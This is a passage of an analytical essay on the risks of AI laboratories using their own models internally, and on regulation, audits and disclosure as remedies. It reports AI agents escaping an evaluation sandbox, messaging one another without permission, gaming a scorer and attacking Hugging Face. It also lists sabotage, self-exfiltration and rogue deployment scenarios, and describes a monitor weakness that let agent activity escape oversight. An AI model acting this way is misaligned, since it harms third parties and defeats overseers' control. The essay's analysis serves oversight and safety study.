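METR concedes that testing before release prevents many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime, and is probably necessary. It also concedes that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft. Another objection is that a public model may have millions of users and an internal one only a few thousand, whom the company knows. METR lists dangers that arise before release but does not estimate how likely they are, so its argument shows that testing before release is insufficient but not that most of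 the danger arises before release.

Testing models earlier also carries risk, because a test is itself an internal use. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR had partly anticipated this when it warned that models could misbehave even during training. A laboratory that tests earlier still needs to protect the public from the tests.

### Losing control of a model that does research

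Stix and colleagues wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025 about two dangers of internal use. In one, a laboratory loses control of a model that is "scheming", meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The scenario has roughly five steps:

1. The company puts the model to work on AI research, because AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable labour.
2. The model is scheming, but the company's tests do not reveal this.
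3. Its work gives it access to code and computing resources, and the company may even use it in place of safety researchers.
4. It uses this access to gain more resources without anyone noticing.
5. By the time the company notices, it can no longer stop or correct the model.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the first step, and much of the third, have already happened. The other steps are less certain. If steps 2, 4 and 5 each had a one in five chance given the steps before them (an invented figure), the chance of the whole scenario would be 0.8%. A company would have to decide whether that risk is acceptable for a harm on this scale, even if a critic could call it remote.

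Some evidence about the later steps comes from METR, which assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments (running without permission), but lacked the means to make these highly robust against a company actively trying to shut them down. Step 4 was therefore plausible on a small scale at that time, but step 5 was not. Models have improved since, so this conclusion may be out of date.

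### Power that outsiders cannot see

The other danger that Stix and colleagues describe could arise even with obedient models. In their scenario, a company automates its research, and each model helps build a better one faster. The company pulls ahead of its competitors and has less reason to release its best models, since keeping them secret protects its lead. Governments and the public then cannot see how capable these models are. The company could use them to gather economic and political power that nobody can check, and democratic institutions could weaken gradually or collapse suddenly.

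This argument depends on how much AI speeds up research and whether one company benefits far more than the others. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If AI speeds up the leader's research by 80% and no one else's, the leader gains almost ten extra months of progress each year. But if its closest competitor is six months behind and both speed up by 80%, the competitor needs only about three and a half months to reach the leader's current position.

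Stix and colleagues also relied on predictions by company leaders, some of which gave dates that were too early. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later Anthropic, probably one of the heaviest users of AI for programming, still put the AI-written share of its own code at "more than 80%". That share had passed 90% by September 2026.

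Some models do seem to stay inside the companies that build them. Anthropic has disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release, and the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was also for internal use only. But a company may withhold a model because it is experimental or unsafe, so these examples do not show that companies are hiding their best work to gain an advantage. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant lack of information about how laboratories use AI internally, so their scenarios are careful reasoning about what could happen, based on little observation.

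### What laboratories write about internal risk

A laboratory's safety framework is its published policy for managing severe risks. In January 2025, METR named OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as examples of a focus on testing before release. Three months later, Stix and colleagues recommended that companies extend their frameworks to cover internal use explicitly. California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish a framework that also describes how they manage the risks of internal use.

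Anthropic began to assess the danger from its own models in more detail in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the models the company had deployed by that summer might act against human intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe, and rated this risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". The report was practice for possible future obligations under the company's framework. The obligations that had come into force until then mainly addressed misuse by people.

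In February 2026 Anthropic set out eight ways in which a model could cause such harm. METR (2026) reviewed the same eight in Anthropic's report on its model Opus 4.6. Six of them start inside the company:

- doing deliberately poor work on safety research
- sabotaging particular safety projects
- hiding weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models
- corrupting the training data of future models
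- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
- running inside the company for a long time without permission

The other two are sabotage of research at other AI developers and sabotage of decisions in major governments. A company with this list is unlikely to have simply assumed that internal use was harmless.

Six months later, Anthropic published a risk report that raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. It is debatable whether this counts as internal use, because contractors are not quite staff or outsiders.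 But it shows that a safeguard can be missing for part of the workforce for a long time, even at a laboratory that writes about such risks.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for disclosing information it did not have to, some of which he found alarming. He had expected a set of mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to report them all. This candour makes the company's report more credible as evidence of what Anthropic believes, but does not make the "low" rating correct.

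Laboratories also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety test results, normally when they release the model. A model used only internally may never get one. Stix and colleagues propose writing a system card before internal use begins and sharing it with selected staff and government agencies.

### An assessment of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, compared the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies with standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

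The median score for risk governance, which concerns who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, which in a bank is one of the controls that might catch a manager's misjudgement. Eight scored zero on having a senior executive responsible for risk. Of the other four, Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25%.

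A framework that matched the highest score on each governance criterion would have reached 75%, so most companies could have done better at the time by adopting practices that at least one competitor already had.

The scores measure only companies' written commitments. A large listed company will normally have an internal audit department whether or not its AI framework mentions it, so a zero does not prove that nobody audits its AI work. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They took their standard from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the assessors. A company might reasonably dispute how much a framework should resemble nuclear safety rules.

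Their finding about risk tolerance is more directly relevant to misperception. All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Nobody can check whether a laboratory has underestimated a risk that it calls "low" unless the laboratory says what "low" means. A record of incidents might eventually contradict an estimate of one chance in 100 per year, but almost any record is compatible with "low" if no number is given.

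Some written commitments had also weakened without a clear explanation. Since the assessment, Anthropic has published its February and August 2026 risk reports, and OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop an evaluation and who can approve restarting it. These changes address some of the gaps in governance but do not establish how much risk either company is willing to accept.

### The attack on Hugging Face

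OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations measure what a model can do without the usual safeguards, so to prevent harm the company relies on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer. OpenAI did not intend the agents to reach the internet or communicate with one another. It had tested the sandbox, and its technical report describes the evaluations as taking place in "a secure environment". The controls reflected OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time and had to leave the agents enough access to do useful work.

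The isolation failed in July 2026, when agents in these evaluations communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and obtained some internal data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems, though OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
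| Late May | An internal team sees an agent communicating without permission and finds instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an evaluation, and those on call advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find a serious compromise and begin repairs |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
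| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI took nine days from the first breach of Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible. By then, about eight weeks had passed since an internal team first noticed something wrong. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

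Isolation was also harder because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out of the sandbox, the chance of at least one getting out would be about 86%. The agents were not independent, however, because they could tell one another what they had found. Someone who judges a sandbox by how well it holds a single agent will overestimate how well it holds thousands.

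### Three accounts of the cause

OpenAI blames both the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. The agents had learned to seek high scores by unintended means, and they persisted with tasks that seemed impossible. They also communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

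OpenAI also accepts that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal evaluations. It was already using AI to monitor most of its internal coding agents by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, but it did not do this for these evaluations. The reason for switching off filters does not explain the lack of monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts people would not have stopped the agents from showing what they could do.

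OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but the test is optimistic because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff received an alert, traced it to the agents and let the evaluation continue.

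METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Their main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. OpenAI reports that some refused.

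This account explains the agents' behaviour better than it explains OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, six of them close to ones that METR had proposed earlier. The two sides also agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well it had investigated the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, which they acknowledge may have introduced errors. They took no payment but received free use of an OpenAI model for the analysis.

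California alleges that OpenAI knew the danger. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. In its lawsuit, filed on 16 November, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also claims that OpenAI protects its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" during training and experiments (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

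These are allegations, and a plaintiff who wants penalties has a reason to describe a mistake as a choice. OpenAI confirms that it deliberately removed some protections, but that does not mean it expected the agents to attack another company. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the state that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI knew about most of these cases before July, the attack was much easier to foresee, but if it found them only when it searched its records afterwards, they suggest instead that harm had been hard to notice.

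OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta both said after the breach that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). These disclosures weaken the claim in OpenAI's technical report that the incident arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". They do little to excuse OpenAI, which should have prepared for a danger that every major laboratory has identified.

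### What OpenAI changed

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, also from October, OpenAI said it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model learns from rewards.

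OpenAI had already announced other changes in August. It was building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Severe alerts now go directly to researchers and security engineers, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the staff who responded to the June alert might have had to stop the evaluation if the system had classed the alert as severe.

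The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and, as of late August, still had its largest planned run on hold. It says this caused significant costs and delays. These are the company's own descriptions, and they show what it intended to do but not how well the new safeguards work.

### Misperceived or accepted

The clearest sign that OpenAI misperceived the risk is its message to Hugging Face on 17 July. OpenAI wrote as a customer that might have been harmed, four days after its own agents had completed the intrusion. If its managers had expected such an attack and accepted the risk, they would probably have checked their agents as soon as Hugging Face disclosed the breach. But the people who sent the message may not have known about the earlier alerts, so it is weaker evidence of what others at OpenAI believed.

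It is hard to say what OpenAI as a whole knew. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company knew in late May that models were reaching the internet. OpenAI says an internal team had noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why the agents' communication mattered. This resembles the incubation period that Turner found before disasters, when different people hold separate pieces of a warning. An organisation can underrate a risk this way even if none of its members has an illusion of control.

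Both conditions in the psychological explanation were nevertheless present. OpenAI had reason to feel in control because it had tested its sandbox, and harm was hard to see because its monitors were not running on the evaluations. But it is unclear from the published accounts why the staff on call in June let the evaluation continue. They may have felt in control because they trusted the sandbox, or they may have thought the agents' activity was a harmless nuisance or wanted to avoid a delay, neither of which involves feeling in control.

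The case that laboratories knew the risk and accepted it is stronger at the level of company policy. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that if AI systems begin to improve themselves, occasional misaligned behaviour could become more common and harder to understand, until people can no longer control it. In the same report, the company wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. A company that wants this option but keeps building may believe that stopping alone would only let its competitors pull ahead. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. A company that accepts whatever risk its competitors are taking does not have to believe that the risk is small.

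A company that writes about a danger may still misjudge its size. Executives may think that frontier AI is dangerous in general but that their own laboratory is unusually careful, as optimistic bias would predict. They would then knowingly accept a risk and also underestimate it. Acceptance and underestimation may also occur in different people at the same company. Its leaders may accept the chance of losing control of a future model, while the engineers evaluating today's model believe that the sandbox will contain it.

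OpenAI's costly pause does not settle the question either. The company may have learned that the risk was greater than it had thought. But the incident also brought public criticism and the prospect of legal action, which would give a company a new reason to reduce the risk even if its original estimate had been correct.

As with the CV-screening tool, predictions made in advance would be better evidence. Before each evaluation, a laboratory could ask its engineers and managers how likely an agent is to reach a system it is not supposed to. If their forecasts average 0.1% over 1,000 evaluations and a thorough search of the records finds 20 such cases, the staff have underestimated the risk twentyfold.

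## Rules, reporting and outside assessment as correctives

A laboratory that asked its staff for such forecasts could keep the results to itself, because laws on AI have mostly dealt with what companies sell or release. These laws may affect how risky AI seems as well as how safe it is. When a company releases a model, customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the company wants them to. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals. If the law doesn't require a report either, outsiders have no record of harm and may wrongly conclude that none occurred.

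A company's staff may know more than the public about problems with its AI. OpenAI's staff received a security alert two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, although no customer had complained. But a company with no duty to report has less reason to collect and count such alerts, so its board could know little more than the public does. This inference is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

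### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper examined the frontier AI laws that the EU, California and New York had adopted by January 2026, and a bill in the United States Congress. They trace the gaps in these laws to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger begins with the sale.

One gap is that a law may not clearly cover internal use. The bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But it would enforce this by banning developers who don't comply from deploying their systems, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would have little effect on a developer that never released its model.

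Assessing a system only at fixed points leaves another gap, because a company can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools with no release date to prompt a fresh assessment. If a model got 1% better at some task each working day, no single change would seem worth reporting, but after 40 working days it would be about 49% better than the model the company assessed.

The third gap is that regulators cannot ask about systems they have never heard of. To show that a law applies, a regulator may need to know how much computing power was used to train a model and what the company uses it for. Yet it may have no power to demand these facts until it has shown that the law applies.

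Kwon and Casper describe ways to close the gaps but do not recommend any. For example, a law could apply to any system that a company relies on for important work, or to any that uses more than a set amount of computing power. The first rule targets the right systems but depends on what companies report about themselves. Regulators could verify the second more easily, but it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

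### What the law requires of internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but both impose separate duties for internal use. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also cover how they review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, though neither law defines "extensively".

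The EU's AI Act applies to a general-purpose model once it is on the market. Under one of its recitals, a model counts as on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's own use. Kwon and Casper think this covers most models that laboratories use internally, because staff normally connect them to tools and company data. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they think this exemption would not cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. These boundaries were still untested in January 2026.

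The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out more detailed measures for companies that sign it. The table compares its rules for systemic-risk models with the two state laws. The EU's incident deadlines come from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), and the rest comes from Kwon and Casper.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
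|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | General safety framework; detailed report once a model is on the market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who decides whether a change to a model needs a new disclosure | The developer | The developer | The developer |

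Kwon and Casper conclude that European regulators would not receive the detailed report for a model that stays inside the company. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital, since a model that counts as on the market would seem to need the report. A laboratory could exploit the ambiguity until a court or regulator settles it.

As of January 2026, New York required developers to register every two years, which told the state who they were but not which models they ran internally. California had no register, but it protected employees who reported dangers, which New York's law did not. Both states asked for summaries without the underlying test results and had no independent way to check the summaries.

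Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, a 2026 law that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). An auditor could check whether a developer follows its published framework, but a developer can comply fully with a weak one.

Laws now address frontier laboratories' internal use of AI, but they mainly concern catastrophes. A bank's CV-screening tool falls under other rules, such as the AI Act's postponed duties for employment systems.

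### Calls for controls on internal use

Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the country's safety framework. One is insufficient control over training, containment and the internal use of models before release. It also lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims and powers to halt deployment, as well as too little protection for whistleblowers.

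The committee wants the government to publish a strategy that explains how existing and new laws will work together. It suggests that Britain may need targeted regulation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A general duty to prevent harm could cover internal use without anyone having to decide when a model counts as "deployed", though courts would have to decide what a developer should have foreseen.

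Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, but companies cooperate voluntarily. The committee objects that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents, and that nobody has to act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. AISI prefers to develop good practice with the industry. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but adds that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements.

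The prime minister, Andy Burnham, discussed the issue with the committee's chair on 30 November. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he quoted a letter from AISI, which found evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models is speeding up development. AISI wrote that how far this will go is "highly uncertain".

The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, has taken a similar position to the committee's. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

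### Inventories and incident reports

An inventory lists the AI systems an organisation uses, and an incident report records what went wrong with one of them. Both could make harm more visible and so correct the organisation's perception of risk. United States federal agencies already publish inventories of their AI uses, so inventories are practical outside the laboratories too.

A useful inventory of the models a laboratory uses internally has to include those the public can also use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues therefore define an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. If the definition covered only unreleased models, a model would leave the inventory once it was released, even if the laboratory still used it to write the code for its successor.

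Incident reporting is limited because a company can report only what it notices. If a legal duty led a company to look harder, it would record more errors even if its systems were no more dangerous. A regulator that punished companies for high error counts would therefore discourage them from looking.

In California and New York, incident reports must note whether an incident was associated with internal use. This will let the states count internal incidents separately, but a low count could still result from poor detection. Kwon and Casper add that incident reports describe failures but not normal operation, so regulators have no baseline for recognising a worrying change.

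The reporting duties also cover only critical or serious incidents, so a laboratory might not have to report an agent that briefly reached the internet and did no damage. Yet a series of such events would be useful evidence about how well the laboratory's sandboxes work.

### Disclosure to outsiders

Regular disclosure could show outsiders how a laboratory uses its models before anything goes wrong. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues propose that developers answer questions about their internal models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. They would give priority to four:

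- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The public would receive a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would see the sensitive details. A separate report would work better than a section in a system card, because research use continues between releases.

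Some of this information is already public. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of its Claude Mythos Preview model before using it widely inside the company. Because Anthropic gave the length of the testing period, outsiders can ask whether a day is enough.

The question about human review shows how disclosure can mislead. Suppose one laboratory reviews 95% of its changes and catches 20% of the faults in them. Another reviews half of its changes, but more carefully, and catches 80% of the faults in them. If faults are spread evenly across changes, the first laboratory catches 19% of all faults and the second catches 40%, yet the first would look safer in a report that gave only the share of changes reviewed. The full list of questions includes one on how developers have stress-tested their safeguards, which would help to reveal the difference,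 but it is not among the four priorities.

Companies have reasonable objections to disclosure. A detailed account of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Figures on computing power could reveal research plans or push competitors to speed up their own internal research. Sharing the details privately reduces these risks, but then the public has to trust whoever sees those details.

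Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues accept that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify and that a developer could understate its risks. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record can be used against them later. This may be too optimistic, since a false statement about an internal system is discovered only if an insider reveals it or an incident exposes it. They do not estimate the cost of reporting, though they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to work out which models it is running.

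### Internal audit that reports to the board

Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board. This independence could correct the problem in the earlier example, where all five members of the risk committee took their estimate from the head of recruitment. An auditor who collects her own evidence gives the board a second estimate that doesn't depend on the first.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three levels at which auditors could work in a frontier laboratory:

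| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether filters work | Quickly | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring and incident response | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, who oversees them and how staff escalate problems | Slowly | Low |

System audits are probably the most relevant to internal use, because they test controls in the environment where staff and agents work. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid for longer, so a company could be tempted to do little else. But a governance audit might confirm that a committee approves every evaluation and still miss that agents can leave the sandbox.

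The EU code of practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. It lets companies choose who does the work. Gomez and colleagues favour flexible arrangements in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. Outsiders may be more independent, but each one who sees technical secrets adds to the security risk.

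The speed of AI development also makes auditing difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three or more would come out between annual audits. More frequent audits would stay relevant but take up more of the safety teams' time. They also cite an earlier analysis by Schuett, who had doubts about how much independence auditors could keep in a fast-moving company led by its founders.

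Even a good audit helps only if the board acts on it. Leaders who have knowingly accepted a risk may ignore an auditor's report, as Enron's executives ignored their risk unit.

### Assessors inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested frontier models through a remote connection, without seeing the systems the models run in. In an embedded assessment, they work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can read agents' logs, question staff and try to defeat the monitoring system, so an embedded assessment is the most direct way to check whether the company has as much control over its AI as it believes.

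The first such assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026, when a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking parts of the system the company uses to monitor its internal agents. He found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an internal agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

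This shows that Anthropic had less control than its monitoring system was meant to provide. It is less clear whether its staff had overestimated their control, because they may have expected a determined tester to find something. An assessor could settle this by asking staff to predict the results before the test.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues want assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. Their design has several further parts:

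- Assessors work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.
- They see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and the company must give a reason for refusing any other request.
- The company may remove sensitive information from a report but not unfavourable findings, and assessors state whether the removals affect their conclusions.
- Serious concerns go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if nobody resolves them.

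Two companies have accepted the principle of outside assessment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Neither commitment guarantees the rest of this design, and both are voluntary, so the companies can withdraw them.

The main practical limit is staffing. Three assessors working at one laboratory all year would do 156 person-weeks of work, 52 times as much as in the pilot at Anthropic, and few organisations are qualified to do such assessments. According to the paper, evaluators may have to take staff away from other safety work. By its own account, the pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI were also short and narrow. The investigators at OpenAI, for instance, could not question the model involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

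Companies may also worry that assessors will take secrets to a competitor. A partial solution comes from banking, where certain senior examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Assessors can also work on the company's own computers and leave their notes behind for review. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that this can be safer than remote testing, which requires the company to send access credentials over the internet.

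The legal risk of outside assessment is harder to remove. An American court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an assessor's findings could likewise be used as evidence against the company that invited the assessment. A company that refuses assessment avoids this risk, so a voluntary system can penalise the more open companies.

The paper mentions a suggested protection that could defeat the purpose of outside assessment: clauses that would let a developer withdraw before assessors publish their findings. Suppose that four of ten assessments, each of a different company, uncover a serious fault, and two of those four companies withdraw. The public would see eight reports, two of them bad, and conclude that 25% of companies have a serious fault when the true share is 40%.

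### Evidence that these measures work

There is some evidence that outside testers find faults that companies have missed. Besides the pilot at Anthropic, British and American government testers examined non-public versions of the filters used by Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, the testers found several ways around the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. This improved actual control, but the filters protect models from their users, so we can learn little from these tests about internal agents.

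The same paper cites research by Vinten and others, who found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. This supports audits in general, but employees may improve mainly at whatever they expect the auditor to check, such as completing forms.

Near-miss reporting in aviation and medicine is a common model for AI. Pilots in the United States can report close calls confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and many hospitals have their own reporting systems. The number of reports is a poor measure of success, because it can rise when danger grows or when staff become more willing to report. Falling accident rates in aviation don't prove that reporting works either, since aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. A better test would compare hospitals that adopted reporting at different times and measure harm by examining randomly chosen patient records.

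The comparison between aviation and AI also depends on whether anyone can see the near miss. A pilot usually knows when another aircraft has come too close. Similarly, an engineer who finds that an agent has accessed the internet when it should not have could report it even if no harm followed. A recruiter has no way of knowing that a screening tool nearly rejected a good candidate, so she cannot report it. Near-miss reporting therefore seems better suited to laboratories' agents than to hiring tools.

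How a company describes a near miss may matter as much as whether it records one. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people are more careful when they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, so a report form could ask what would have followed if nobody had noticed the error.

No study appears to have tested whether any of the four measures makes managers' estimates of the risk from internal AI systems more accurate or reduces the harm those systems do. A large company could test audits by introducing them first in a randomly chosen half of its departments, then comparing managers' estimates with measured error rates in both halves.

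### Paperwork and felt control

These measures could also make misjudgement worse. Suppose reviewers catch 20% of a tool's errors but managers believe they catch 40%. Managers expect 60 of every 100 errors to get through, when 80 do. The company then introduces an inventory, a policy and a quarterly report. Reviewers still catch 20%, but managers now believe they catch 70% and expect only 30 errors to get through. The actual number is still 80, which is now 2.7 times what managers expect, up from 1.3 times.

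No study has shown that AI compliance work has this effect, but such an effect would be consistent with Green's argument about human oversight rules and with the study in which female Marines underestimated their risk of pregnancy after reviewing their contraceptive history.

Disclosure rules can also add to the problem. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues cite a warning from METR that companies may examine their own practices less closely if they have to publish what they find. A developer might also defend weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's disclosure of weaker ones, or treat a list of recommended disclosures as all it needs to do.

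Paperwork is still useful because a company cannot test a tool that is missing from its inventory, and a written safety claim gives an assessor something to check. A report is most likely to give false reassurance when it lists safeguards without measuring how well they work. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could require the underlying test data and methods along with the quarterly summaries. A laboratory would then have to state how many planted faults its monitors caught, and a regulator with enough expertise could repeat the test.
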